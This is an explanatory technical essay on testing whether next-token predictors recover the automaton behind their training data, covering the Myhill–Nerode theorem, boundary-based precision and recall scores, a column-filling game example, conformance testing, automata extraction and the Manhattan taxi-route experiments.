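# Accurate next-token prediction without coherent recovery of the underlying state

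## Sequence predictors, automata and equivalent histories

A next-token predictor takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Tokens come from a fixed, finite list and can be pieces of words, chess squares or compass directions. Large language models are next-token predictors. Researchers also train much smaller ones on sequences from domains with fully known rules, such as board games and street networks. The training data in these domains contain only the moves, not the board positions or street corners they lead to, so anyone who wants to know whether a trained model keeps track of these has to find out from its predictions or internal activity.

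In the best-known case, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers (the neural-network design behind today's language models) on taxi trips in Manhattan. Each trip was written as an origin, a destination and a sequence of compass directions, and the models were trained to predict the next direction. Their first choice was a legal turn, meaning one for which a street exists, nearly 100% of the time. The researchers then drew the street map implied by the models' routes, adding a street wherever a route needed one that Manhattan lacks. The map contained streets labelled north-west that run east, and others that could exist only as flyovers.

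Researchers disagree about what such a map reveals about the inside of a model. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found that one of these models does hold an accurate internal map but sometimes loses track of its position on it. There is no dispute that a predictor can be right about almost every turn while its routes, taken together, do not describe the city.

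### Automata and legal sequences

A *history* is the sequence of tokens seen so far, and a *continuation* is any sequence that may follow it. Many papers call these the prefix and the suffix. In this section, sx is the history s followed by the continuation x, and m(a | s) is the probability that a predictor m gives to token a after s.

The rules of the domain take the form of a deterministic finite automaton, or DFA. It has a finite set of states, including a start state, and a rule δ that determines the next state from the current state and the token. Some states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a sequence if reading it leaves the automaton in an accepting state. The definition in this form dates back to Rabin and Scott's *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* (1959). In lecture notes from 1957, quoted in Salomaa's *Myhill, Church and Others*, the logician John Myhill gave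 combination locks and cash registers as examples, since the state of such a machine depends only on its previous state and the latest input.

Vafa and colleagues add a simplification that suits games and maps. One state is the *reject state*, no token leads out of it, and every other state accepts. A sequence is *legal* if it does not end in the reject state. It follows that every beginning of a legal sequence is legal, and that nothing can repair a sequence after its first illegal token. Legality also ignores frequency. A turn that drivers take once in a million trips is as legal as one they take every day. (Grouping histories by the probabilities of their futures gives a different notion, the causal states of computational mechanics.)

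A duty roster makes a small example. Each day is either duty (d) or rest (r), and the only rule is that nobody works three days running. The automaton has to count the duties since the last rest day, and four states are enough:

| State | Duties since the last rest day | Next state after r | Next state after d |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ (start) | none | q₀ | q₁ |
| q₁ | one | q₀ | q₂ |
| q₂ | two | q₀ | reject |
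| reject | rule already broken | reject | reject |

### When two histories count as the same

Let L be a language, which in this field just means a set of sequences; here it is the set of legal ones. Two histories are equivalent if no continuation can tell them apart:

s₁ ∼ s₂ if and only if, for every x, s₁x and s₂x are both in L or both outside it.

Two histories are equivalent with respect to a language L if no continuation x, including the empty one, puts exactly one of them in L. Malkin (2022), in *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem and Implications*, calls an x that does so a distinguishing extension. Equivalence sorts all possible histories into classes. The Myhill–Nerode theorem states that L is regular, meaning that some DFA accepts exactly the sequences in L, if and only if the number of classes is finite. The classes are then the states of the smallest such DFA.

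The rosters rd and ddrd differ in length and in number of duties, but both end one duty after a rest day, in state q₁. Whatever days follow, either both rosters stay legal or both break the rule, so by the theorem they share one state. The rosters ddr and rd belong to different states, q₀ and q₁, even though either can be followed by duty or rest. No single token separates them, but the continuation dd does, because ddrdd is legal and rddd is not. The single token d separates q₂ from q₀ and from q₁, and the empty continuation separates the reject state from all three. There are therefore four classes, and no automaton with fewer than four states can enforce the rule.

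To prove the theorem, we first show that a DFA with n states gives at most n classes. If two histories bring the DFA to the same state, it accepts the same continuations after both, so they are equivalent. For the converse, we construct an automaton whose states are the classes. It starts in the class of the empty history, and token a leads from the class of s to the class of sa. The choice of s within its class doesn't matter, because s₁ ∼ s₂ implies s₁a ∼ s₂a. If some x separated s₁a from s₂a, then ax would separate s₁ from s₂. A class is accepting if its members lie in L. This automaton accepts exactly L with one state per class, and by the first half of the proof, no DFA for L has fewer states.

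A designer can write down an automaton with more states than it needs. A roster automaton might have separate states for "no days yet" and "rested yesterday", even though both permit the same continuations. Merging them does not change which rosters pass, so Malkin treats such states as equivalent. Two situations are the same state if they permit the same continuations, whatever labels the designer gave them. Rosenberg (2006), in *State*, informally describes a system's state as "that fragment of its history that allows it to behave correctly in the future."

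The theorem has two names because it came in two versions. Under Myhill's relation, from 1957, two sequences are equivalent if swapping one for the other inside any longer sequence never changes whether that longer sequence is in the language. The version above considers only what follows the two sequences. Rabin and Scott printed both versions and presented the one-sided one as a simplification of a theorem by Nerode (1958), in *Linear automaton transformations*. They also explain why the one-sided version can need fewer classes. For an automaton with n states, their proof bounds the number of Myhill's classes only by nⁿ, which is 256 for the roster, while the one-sided relation never has more than n classes.

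Some languages have infinitely many classes. Malkin gives the example of the set of sequences with equally many 0s and 1s. A run of k ones completes a sequence in this language after k zeros but not after any other number of zeros, so each k needs its own class and no finite automaton can recognize the language. The tests could start with street networks and games such as Othello because a street network has finitely many corners and Othello has finitely many positions. Vafa and colleagues name the restriction to finite automata as the main limitation of their method.

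### What it means to recover an automaton

A predictor m accepts a continuation a₁a₂…aₖ after s if it gives positive probability to each token in turn: m(a₁ | s) > 0, m(a₂ | sa₁) > 0, and so on. Vafa and colleagues say that a predictor *recovers* the automaton if, for every state q other than the reject state and every history s that leads to q, the continuations that m accepts after s are exactly those that are legal from q. They say that it satisfies *exact next-token prediction* if the same holds for single tokens, meaning that for every such q and s and every token a, m(a | s) > 0 if and only if δ(q, a) is not the reject state.

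Recovery sounds like the stronger condition, since it covers continuations of every length. Their Proposition 2.3 states that the two are equivalent.

*Recovery implies exactness.* If the accepted and legal continuations agree at every length, they agree on single tokens, which are continuations of length one.

*Exactness implies recovery.* Let s be a legal history that ends in q, and let x = a₁…aₖ be any continuation.

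- If x is legal from q, then so is every beginning of x. Each token of x therefore comes after a legal history and is itself legal there, so by exactness it has positive probability, and m accepts x.
- If x is illegal from q, let aᵢ be the first token that leads to the reject state. The history sa₁…aᵢ₋₁ is still legal, so exactness applies to it and gives aᵢ probability zero. Hence m does not accept x. ∎

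The second case has to go through the *first* illegal token. Exactness constrains the predictor only after legal histories, and once a sequence has gone wrong the predictor may do anything. (The published proof argues from the last token, which works only if everything before it is legal.)

Real predictors almost never give a token a probability of exactly zero, so under this definition a trained transformer would accept every sequence. In practice, the tester picks an acceptance threshold ε, such as 0.01, and counts a token as accepted if its probability is above ε. The same proof works with ε in place of zero.

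Recovery requires a model to reject every illegal sequence and accept every legal one. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) test only the first requirement, which they call soundness. They do so because E. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that no learner can be sure of identifying the full language from sample sequences alone, even if the language is regular.

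### Why near-perfect accuracy is not near-recovery

The proposition has no approximate version. The Manhattan models seem to come very close to exact next-token prediction, but it doesn't follow that they come very close to recovering the map. Measured accuracy is an average over the histories in a test set, most of which are typical. A history that appears once in a million tests changes that average by at most a millionth. The proposition requires exact prediction after every legal history, including the great majority that appear in no test set.

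Suppose a roster predictor makes no errors except after rosters that open with ten rest days, where it does not follow the rule at all. If a coin toss decides between duty and rest on each day when duty is allowed, about one roster in a thousand opens this way. The predictor then scores at least 99.9% on average, even though it has not recovered a four-state automaton.

Errors also add up along a sequence. If each turn had an independent 99% chance of being legal, a 60-turn route would be entirely legal about 55% of the time. Actual errors are not independent, and they cluster where the histories are unusual. When Vafa and colleagues drew origins and destinations at random, rather than the way they were drawn for the training trips, the share of fully legal routes fell from above 95% to between 65% and 80%. In chess, Balogh and Jelasity trained models that chose legal moves between 99.75%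 and 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games, but still found legal games after which the same models chose an illegal move.

The usual score also differs from exactness because it checks only whether the model's top-ranked token is legal, whereas exactness concerns every token the model accepts. In the roster, rest is always legal, so a predictor that ranks rest first every day gets a perfect score after every history, typical or not, even if it keeps no count of duties.

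### Fragmenting and conflating

A predictor that recovers the automaton accepts the same continuations after any two histories that reach the same state, because it accepts exactly those that are legal from that state. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, it accepts different sets of continuations after two histories that reach different states of the smallest DFA. A predictor can err by treating histories that reach the same state differently, or by treating histories that reach different states of the smallest DFA as equivalent.

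*Fragmenting* is treating histories that reach one state as if they reached several. Suppose a roster predictor counts total duties instead of consecutive duties. It accepts another duty after rd but rejects one after ddrd, though both histories lead to q₁. Rejecting a legal duty only adds rest, so the predictor may never produce an illegal roster, and a test of whether its choices are legal can miss the error completely. Comparing its predictions after the two histories easily reveals the error. If two histories reach the same state and the predictor accepts a continuation after only one of them, it is wrong about one of them whether or not the continuation is legal, so the tester needs to know only that the histories share a state.

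*Conflating* is treating histories that reach different states as if they reached the same one. A roster predictor that tracks only whether yesterday was a duty day cannot distinguish q₁ from q₂, so it permits the same days after rd as after rdd. Detecting this requires a continuation that separates the two states, and here the single token d is enough. The shortest continuation that separates q₀ from q₁ is dd, so a test confined to the next token would pass a predictor that had merged them. Vafa and colleagues therefore base their scores on the shortest separating continuations, which they call the boundary between two states.

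The two failures need separate tests because a predictor can trivially avoid one of them. If it gives the same answer after every history, it never fragments a state, but it conflates all of them. The same trade-off applies to the two requirements in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), that a model's predictions "respect state" and "distinguish state".

Neither word exactly describes a predictor that sorts histories correctly but has the wrong rule. For example, a predictor that allows three duties in a row instead of two still keeps q₀, q₁ and q₂ apart, but it accepts one duty too many from each. A tester who checks whether dd separates q₀ from q₁ will find that the predictor accepts dd after both, and may record a conflation. The predictor does distinguish the two states, but on the third day instead of the second.

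All of these definitions concern what a model accepts, so a researcher can apply them without examining its internal activity. The main alternative is a *probe*, a small classifier, often linear, trained to read a fact such as the current intersection from that activity. An accurate probe shows that the activity encodes the fact, but not that the model uses it to choose the next token.

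## A column-filling game and the tests derived from it

Vafa and colleagues introduce their tests with a simplified version of Connect 4 called *cumulative Connect-4*. The board is an upright grid with seven columns and n rows. Two players take turns dropping a disc into any column that still has room, and the disc falls until it lands on the bottom or on another disc. Play continues until the board is full, even if a player gets four in a row, so every game lasts 7n moves and is recorded as the sequence of column numbers chosen.

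A move is legal if its column has room, so the state consists of the seven column heights, regardless of who played which disc or in what order. Each column can hold 0 to n discs, which gives (n + 1)⁷ states.

A predictor that gives every column a probability of 1/7 after every history has no information about the board, yet for n = 1000 its guesses are legal 99.9% of the time across all states. Each column has 1,001 possible heights and is full at only one of them, so the share of states with no full column is (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%. Every guess is legal in those states, and most guesses are legal in the rest.

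The score is this high because the board is tall. With the six rows of an ordinary Connect 4 board, only 34% of states have no full column, and a random guess is legal 86% of the time. Even on the tall board, the model would almost never finish a game without an illegal move, because a complete game puts exactly 1,000 discs in each column, and 7,000 random guesses do that about once in a hundred billion tries.

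### Interior and boundary

The know-nothing model does well because most boards permit the same moves for a long time. If every column holds fewer than k discs, any sequence of n − k moves is legal, regardless of the exact heights. Two such boards with different heights are different states, but a tester who looks only a few moves ahead cannot tell them apart. Vafa and colleagues define an interior and a boundary to measure how much two states have in common and where they differ.

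Let L(q) be the set of non-empty continuations that are legal from state q. The *interior* of two states is the set of continuations that are legal from both:

I(q₁, q₂) = L(q₁) ∩ L(q₂)

The *boundary* contains the shortest continuations that are legal from q₁ and illegal from q₂:

B(q₁, q₂) = { a₁…aₖ in L(q₁) but not in L(q₂), where a₁…aⱼ is in I(q₁, q₂) for every j < k }

A boundary continuation is thus legal from both states up to its last token, which is legal only from q₁. "Shortest" means that no shorter beginning of the continuation is itself legal from q₁ and illegal from q₂, so a boundary can contain continuations of many different lengths. Keeping only these continuations loses no information, because any continuation that is legal from q₁ and illegal from q₂ has a first token that is illegal from q₂, and the part up to and including that token belongs to the boundary.

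Vafa and colleagues illustrate the definitions with two boards that have the same legal next moves. The shortest continuation in their boundary has 4 moves and the longest has 30. They put the number of shared continuations of length 29 at about 8.8 × 10²⁷, which is too high, since seven columns allow only 7²⁹ ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁴ sequences of 29 moves. The boundary lengths imply a tighter limit. If the longest boundary continuation has 30 moves, the two boards have room for exactly 29 moves in common, so every shared continuation of length 29 is a reordering of the same 29 moves. There can be at most about 3 × 10²⁰ of these, which is still a very large number of continuations that don't distinguish the boards.

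### Ten continuations on a small board

A whole boundary can be written out for a board with two columns and three rows. Let (i, j) be the state with i discs in column 1 and j in column 2. The empty board, (0,0), and the board after the history 11, (2,0), have the same legal next moves because both columns are open on each board.

From (2,0), column 1 has room for one more disc and column 2 for three. Everything that fits there also fits on the empty board, so the interior consists of the sequences with at most one 1 and at most three 2s. There are 13 of them. The boards part at the second 1, which fits only on the empty board. A boundary continuation therefore ends with the second 1, and before it come one other 1 and up to three 2s. In other words, it consists of a 2s, a 1, b 2s and a final 1, with a + b ≤ 3:

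| Number of 2s (a + b) | Boundary continuations from (0,0) against (2,0) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11 |
| 1 | 211, 121 |
| 2 | 2211, 2121, 1221 |
| 3 | 22211, 22121, 21221, 12221 |

Altogether, 55 continuations are legal from the empty board and illegal from (2,0), and each begins with one of these ten. On a board with 1,000 rows, column 1 would still have room for 998 more discs after the same two, so no continuation of fewer than 999 moves could distinguish the states.

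The boundary between two states depends on their order. From (2,0) against (0,0) it is empty, even though the states are different, because every continuation that fits on the fuller board also fits on the empty one. The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that some continuation is allowed from one of two distinct states and not from the other, but it doesn't specify which state allows it. Vafa and colleagues write that two distinct states must have a true boundary, but this is guaranteed in at least one order, not necessarily both.

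In the column game, the boundary is empty whenever the first board has at least as many discs as the second in every column. This happens for 84 of the 240 ordered pairs of distinct states on the small board. It becomes rarer as columns are added, falling to about 2% of pairs with seven columns and six rows. It never happens for two different boards with the same number of discs, since each has more room than the other in some column. Adding an end-of-game token, legal only on a full board, would eliminate empty boundaries. For example, the continuation 1222 fills the board from (2,0), so the end token can follow it, but from (0,0) it leaves two empty places, so the end token would be illegal.

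### Comparing the model's boundary with the true one

A model draws its own distinctions, which may or may not match those of the game. Let A(s) be the set of continuations that the model accepts after history s. In practice this depends on an acceptance threshold. The model's boundary between two histories has the same form as the true boundary between two states:

Bₘ(s₁, s₂) = { x₁…xₖ in A(s₁) but not in A(s₂), where x₁…xⱼ is in both for every j < k }

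It takes histories as its arguments because the model may fragment a state. Suppose s₁ leads to q₁ and s₂ leads to q₂. *Boundary recall* is the share of the true boundary that the model gets right:

recall = |B(q₁, q₂) ∩ (A(s₁) \ A(s₂))| / |B(q₁, q₂)|

The backslash means "but not in", and the vertical bars count the members of a set. *Boundary precision* is the share of the model's boundary that corresponds to real differences:

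precision = |Bₘ(s₁, s₂) ∩ (L(q₁) \ L(q₂))| / |Bₘ(s₁, s₂)|

Neither formula counts the interior, so the enormous number of continuations that two boards share cannot inflate these scores the way it inflated scores on the next-token test.

Vafa and colleagues get three scores from these two formulas by applying them to two kinds of pairs of histories. When the histories lead to different states, averaging boundary precision and recall over many pairs gives *distinction precision* and *distinction recall*. When both histories lead to the same state, the average boundary precision is the *compression precision*. Recall has no meaning in this case because there is no true boundary to find.

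For any single pair of histories, compression precision is either 0 or 1. Every difference the model draws between the two histories is false, so a single one makes the precision 0. If the model draws none, the formula gives 0/0, and Vafa and colleagues set the score to 1 because the boundary is correctly empty. An average of 0.5 therefore means that the model distinguished the two histories in about half of the pairs, but it does not measure how large the differences were.

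The know-nothing model accepts every continuation after every history. Between (0,0) and (2,0) it draws none of the ten true distinctions, so its recall is 0/10. Its distinction precision there is again 0/0, but this time the boundary is wrongly empty, so the convention does not apply and the score is undefined. Between the histories 12 and 21, which both lead to (1,1), it draws no false distinctions, so its compression precision is a perfect 1. In the order (2,0) against (0,0), recall is undefined for any model because there are no true distinctions to recall.

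Four other predictors show what affects the scores. The *disc counter* tracks only the number of discs on the board, so it accepts both columns until six discs are down and then predicts the end of the game. The *alternator* tracks exactly which columns have room, but it never plays the same column twice in a row unless the other is full. The *one-slip predictor* is exact except that it rejects column 1 after the history 21, and the last predictor is exact everywhere.

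| Predictor | Compression precision, 12 against 21 | Distinction precision, (0,0) against (2,0) | Distinction recall, (0,0) against (2,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know-nothing model | 1 | no value (0/0) | 0/10 |
| Disc counter | 1 | 20/32 | 4/10 |
| Alternator | 0 | 1/2 | 2/10 |
| One-slip predictor | 0 | 9/9 | 9/10 |
| Exact predictor | 1 | 10/10 | 10/10 |

The disc counter accepts up to six more moves on the empty board and up to four more after the sequence 11, so its boundary is all 32 sequences of five moves. Twenty of these are legal from the empty board and none is legal from (2,0), so the precision is 20/32. The disc counter's boundary also includes the four longest members of the true boundary, which have five moves. Recall counts every boundary continuation equally, which is generous here to a model that distinguishes the two positions only at the fifth move.

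After the history 11, the alternator rejects another 1, although there is room for it. Its boundary contains one false distinction, 1, and one true distinction, 2121. Its recall also counts 121, because the alternator accepts that sequence on the empty board but not after 11. However, after 11 the alternator rejects 121 at the first move, while the game forbids it only at the third. Recall checks whether the model accepts each continuation but ignores the move at which it rejects one, so some of a model's recall can be accidental.

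The alternator and the one-slip predictor always choose legal moves, so both pass a next-token test. Compression precision detects a fault in both but does not distinguish between them. The alternator's habit affects every pair of histories that end with different moves, as long as both columns have room, while the one-slip predictor goes wrong after only one history. Measuring this difference requires an average over many pairs.

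The one-slip predictor also shows that the order of the histories matters for compression. It accepts column 1 after 12 but rejects it after 21, so the score is 0 for 12 against 21. After 12 it accepts everything that it accepts after 21, so the boundary for 21 against 12 is empty and the score is 1. Testing in only one direction will therefore miss some fragmented states, which comparing each pair both ways avoids.

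### Conformance testing

Engineers have long told states apart by what may follow them. In *conformance testing*, a tester checks whether a device with hidden inner workings behaves as specified by an automaton. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical procedure, the W-method of Chow and Vasilevskii, which uses two sets of sequences. A *state cover* C contains a sequence that leads to each state of the specification. A *characterization set* W contains, for every two inequivalent states, a *distinguishing sequence* that one state accepts and the other rejects. The paper's definition allows either state to be the one that accepts, so the problem of the empty boundary does not arise.

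For the small column game, W can consist of the empty sequence and the six runs 1, 11, 111, 2, 22 and 222. The runs of 1s test how much room is left in column 1, and the runs of 2s do the same for column 2. The empty sequence separates a full board from a game that already contains an illegal move. Together, the seven sequences distinguish all 17 states, including the reject state. The W-method needs only 11 to separate (0,0) from (2,0), while the boundary between them has ten members. One distinguishing sequence is enough to show that two states differ in the specification, but the full boundary allows a graded score for how much of the difference a model has learned.

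The test suite is C · Σ^≤(k+1) · W. Each test is a sequence from the state cover C, followed by up to k + 1 arbitrary tokens and then a sequence from W. *A New Perspective on Conformance Testing* explains that when k = 0, tests with no middle token check that every state of the specification exists in the device, and tests with one middle token check that every move leads to the right state. The first check resembles the distinction scores, and the second resembles compression precision, because a state has to behave the same whether the device reaches it by the old route or a new one. The one-slip predictor fails the test 211, which starts with 2, adds a 1 and ends with the run 1 from W.

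If a device passes the suite and has at most k more states than the specification, it is also guaranteed to accept exactly the same sequences as the specification, out of infinitely many. Sampled scores give no such guarantee. For the small game and k = 0, the suite needs at most 17 × 3 × 7 = 357 tests.

The limit on extra states is essential. Suppose a predictor is exact except that it rejects column 2 after 2121, and the state cover reaches every legal board by playing its 1s before its 2s. Then no test in the suite begins with 21212, so the predictor passes them all. As an automaton, it needs three more states than the game to track the moves leading to its error, so a suite with k = 3 would catch it. But the number of tests roughly doubles with every extra state, and allowing for 20 takes about half a billion tests even in this tiny game. A trained transformer can respond differently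 to any two histories, so testers can't assume a small bound on its extra states and have to use samples.

Some authors use "distinguishing sequence" more strictly. In *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) it means a single sequence that distinguishes the current state from all others. Deciding whether an automaton has such a sequence is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The problem becomes tractable if the tester may choose each input based on the earlier outputs.

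Some automata have no such sequence. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* recounts a theorem by Edward Moore, who found an automaton in which any two states can be distinguished, but no single experiment can determine the starting state. The small column game has the same property. To separate (3,1) from (3,0), a sequence has to reach its third 2 before its first 1, since column 1 is already full. To separate (1,3) from (0,3), it has to reach its third 1 before its first 2. No sequence can do both. Choosing each move after seeing the previous answer does not help, because every answer is the same until the first refusal, which ends the game.

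A tester can avoid this difficulty with a trained predictor by feeding it the same history as often as needed and trying a different continuation each time. Engineers call the corresponding feature of a machine a *reliable reset*, an input that always returns the machine to the same state.

### Extracting an automaton from a network

Conformance testing compares a device with a known automaton, while *automata learning* tries to construct an unknown automaton from the answers to questions. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) describes the standard algorithm, L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987 and builds on the Myhill–Nerode theorem. The learner can ask a teacher two kinds of questions. In a *membership query*, it asks whether a particular sequence is in the language. In an *equivalence query*, it presents a complete automaton and asks whether it is correct. If the automaton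 is incorrect, the teacher returns a counterexample, which is a sequence that the automaton wrongly accepts or rejects.

L* keeps a table with histories as rows and continuations as columns, and fills it in with membership queries. Two histories with identical rows count as one state until a new continuation separates them. When every move from a known state leads to a row already in the table, L* builds an automaton and checks it with an equivalence query. A counterexample adds a new continuation to the columns, and the process repeats.

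On the small column game, L* first proposes the know-nothing model, which has a single state in which both columns are always open. The table begins with only the empty history and the empty continuation. The sequences 1 and 2 are both legal, so those two histories look the same as the empty one. The teacher might reply with 1111, which is illegal. The learner then adds the continuation 111 to the table, which separates the empty board, where 111 is legal, from the board after one 1, where it is not.

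In *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?*, Menaged, Lior and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents act as the learner and use the same two kinds of query to uncover a hidden automaton. The agents sometimes made nontrivial discoveries but were far less robust and efficient than the classical algorithms.

L* can also use a neural network as its teacher, and Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) did this with recurrent networks in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state vector, after each token. The networks in this paper gave a yes or no after the last token. Such a network can easily answer a membership query by classifying the sequence, but an equivalence query is hard because nobody can compare a network with an automaton on infinitely many sequences.

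Their solution is to build a second, rougher automaton from the network's internal activity. They group the state vectors into regions, starting with one region for everything, and treat each region as a state. Then they explore this automaton and the one proposed by L* side by side. When the two disagree about a sequence, the network's output determines which is wrong. If the L* automaton is wrong, the sequence is a counterexample. If the grouping is wrong, they split a region and restart the comparison. Even when the two automata agree, both may still differ from the network, so the method cannot prove that no errors remain.

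Earlier extraction methods fixed the grouping in advance. In 1996, Omlin and Giles divided the range of each number in the state vector into equal intervals and demonstrated this on networks with 8 such numbers. With 50 numbers and only two intervals for each, there are 2⁵⁰ regions. When Weiss and colleagues tried this approach on their own networks, they could not extract a complete automaton in 1,000 seconds, and the unfinished ones often had more than 60,000 states. Their own method recovered the correct automaton for each of seven small benchmark languages in under two seconds.

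The search also found errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network, trained to recognize simple email addresses, made no mistakes on 40,000 training sequences or 2,000 test sequences. The search soon found that it accepted 25.net, which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample within 400 seconds. Another network, trained to recognize balanced parentheses, was perfect on about 44,600 training sequences, but the search found an unbalanced sequence that it accepted. These networks are yes-or-no classifiers, so their errors differ from those of a next-token predictor, but the errors also show that a perfect test score doesn't establish that a network has learned the underlying rule.

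Extraction works worst on networks that have learned the wrong rule. After 178 seconds, L* proposed a 134-state automaton for the email network, and the automaton's accuracy on the training sequences was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton describes this network's behavior. The tests by Vafa and colleagues avoid this problem by not extracting an automaton from the model. They compare the model's outputs with the true automaton, one pair of histories at a time, so they work only in domains where the tester already knows the rules.

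## Taxi routes in Manhattan: legal turns and an inconsistent map

The Manhattan experiment applies these scores to an automaton with about 21 million states. Vafa and colleagues built a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets from OSMnx, a software library for street maps. Every street in the graph is one-way, so a two-way street counts twice. Each has a length and one of eight compass labels (N, NE, E and so on). No intersection has two exits with the same label, so the current intersection and the direction determine the next intersection, as an automaton requires. The median number of exits is two and the maximum is four.

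A sequence starts with a token for the origin and a token for the destination, continues with one compass direction per street, and closes with an end token. Once a trip is under way, only the current intersection and the destination affect what may follow, so the state is this pair. Two taxis that set out from different places are in the same state if they are now at the same corner and bound for the same destination. There are 4,580² such pairs, and one more state for finished trips brings the total to 20,976,401. (This leaves out the few thousand states in which the automaton has not yet read the destination.)

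The destination affects legality only through the end token, which is legal at the destination and nowhere else. Any turn onto an existing street is legal, even if it leads directly away from the destination, and a route can circle the same block five times and still be legal. The automaton therefore describes Manhattan's streets but not sensible driving, which makes up two of the three training sets.

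### Three training sets

The New York City Taxi & Limousine Commission publishes where each ride began and ended, but not the route. Vafa and colleagues used rides from January to March 2014 and matched each pickup and drop-off to the nearest intersection. After they removed duplicates and rides that left Manhattan, about 3.4 million remained. They then constructed the routes in three ways.

The *shortest paths* dataset contains the shortest route by distance for each ride. Its 2.9 million routes cover about one in seven possible pairs of origin and destination.

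For *noisy shortest paths*, they imitated traffic by lengthening every street by a random amount. They drew each amount from a gamma distribution whose mean is the street's length, then computed the shortest routes on the altered map. They did this with 50 altered maps, so the same ride could produce several different routes.

The *random walks* were generated without the taxi records. Each walk started at a random intersection and took random exits until it reached a length picked between 3 and 100. The place where it stopped became its destination.

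| Training set | Routes | Tokens | Parameters in the model | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 120 million | 89.3 million | until it began to overfit |
| Noisy shortest paths | 30.6 million | 1.7 billion | 1.5 billion | 5 |
| Random walks | 90.6 million | 4.7 billion | 1.5 billion | 1 |

All the models use the architecture of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Vafa and colleagues trained a small and a large version on each dataset and reported the one that did better on held-out routes. This was the small version for shortest paths and the large version for noisy paths and random walks. Comparing the shortest-paths and random-walk models therefore mixes the effect of the routes with the effects of model size and data size. Comparing the two large models is cleaner. They have the same architecture, and the noisy-paths model processed more tokens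 in total, 8.4 billion against 4.7 billion, because it went through its data five times. However, the random walks contain three times as many different routes.

### Legal turns and short routes

No origin-destination pair appears in both the training and the test data, so a model can't answer a test question by repeating a memorized route. On new pairs, each model produced a legal route between 96% and 99% of the time when it always chose its top-ranked token. For the shortest-paths model, 97% of the routes were the true shortest. For the noisy-paths model, 94% were the shortest on at least one of the 50 altered maps.

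The models also did well on the two standard diagnostics. The next-token test measures how often a model's top-ranked token is legal. All three scores round to 1.00, though none was perfect, and an untrained transformer scored 0.03. For the second diagnostic, Vafa and colleagues trained a linear probe to read the current intersection from each model's last layer. It was right 91% of the time for the shortest-paths model, 92% for the noisy-paths model and 99% for the random-walk model, compared with 10% for the untrained one.

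### Running the tests on 21 million states

To measure compression precision, Vafa and colleagues need two histories that lead to the same state. They build them backwards:

1. They draw a current intersection and a destination at random.
2. They draw a length at random, short enough that the whole trip can still end within 100 moves. From the current intersection, they then take two random walks of that length against the direction of the streets. Read forwards, each walk is a history that ends at the chosen intersection.
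3. They sample 30 complete continuations from the model after the first history, using only tokens with a probability above the acceptance threshold, ε = 0.01.
4. They feed the same continuations to the model after the second history. If every token in all 30 again has a probability above 0.01, the pair scores 1. A single token at or below the threshold makes the score 0.

Thirty samples can miss a difference but cannot invent one, so the result is an upper bound on the score for the full boundary.

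According to the paper's main text, a history enters the test only if the model gives every token in it a probability above ε. The appendix omits this condition from its step-by-step account of the backward walks. The filter excludes histories that the model would never produce, but it also means that each model is tested on a different selection of histories. The random-walk model learned to predict random walks, so most should pass. A model of shortest paths gives very little probability to a turn in the wrong direction, so the filter should leave it mainly with histories that are short or happen to resemble efficient trips. The three compression scores are therefore averages over different histories, selected using each model's own probabilities.

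When Beckmann and colleagues ran the original code on the random-walk model, 2,500 attempts yielded 1,936 scored pairs, which may indicate how many histories drop out. They don't explain why the other 564 went unscored, but the filter is an obvious possible cause.

To compute the distinction scores, Vafa and colleagues sample two different states, build a history for each, and compare the model's boundary with the true one. Because neither boundary is small enough to list in full, they limit the true boundary to continuations of at most five tokens and estimate the model's from 30 sampled continuations. They report scores averaged over 1,000 pairs of states.

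### One model that separates states but fragments them

| Model | Next-token test | Probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True map | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The standard errors are 0.02 or less. Beckmann and colleagues ran the original code on the released models and got similar compression scores of 0.101, 0.054 and 0.524.

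The shortest-paths and noisy-paths models do badly on all three new scores. When two histories lead to the same state, each model almost always accepts some continuation after one history and rejects it after the other. Only about a third of the distinctions the models make between different states are correct. Their low recall is harder to interpret. A continuation on the true boundary need not be an efficient route, so a model that has learned efficient driving could reject it after both histories even if it represents the taxi's location exactly.

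The random-walk model draws practically every true distinction between different states and almost no false ones. But in half of the pairs that share a state, it treats the two as being in different states.

Its near-perfect distinction scores are less impressive than they look because Manhattan's intersections are easy to tell apart. Beckmann and colleagues grouped the intersections by their legal turns and found 104 different sets of turns, with the most common set covering just under 10% of intersections. Two random intersections therefore have different legal turns more than 90% of the time, and a single turn is usually enough to tell them apart. By contrast, telling two positions apart on the 1,000-row board of cumulative Connect-4 can take hundreds of moves.

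Vafa and colleagues found that the shortest-paths model's compression score falls as the number of two-way streets at the current intersection rises. They do not explain why.

Both large models have the same architecture, so the difference between them probably comes from the routes they were trained on. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa suggests a reason using Othello, where random play would show a model "the full set of possible moves", including bad ones that champions avoid. Similarly, random walks use every exit of an intersection equally often, while the shortest routes may never use some exits.

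### One turn ahead and all the way to the destination

The random-walk model's compression score depends heavily on the length of the continuations tested. The score is 100% when continuations are one token long and 50% when they run to the end of the trip. When two histories reach the same state, the model therefore accepts the same next turns after both, and any disagreement appears later, where a next-token test would not detect it.

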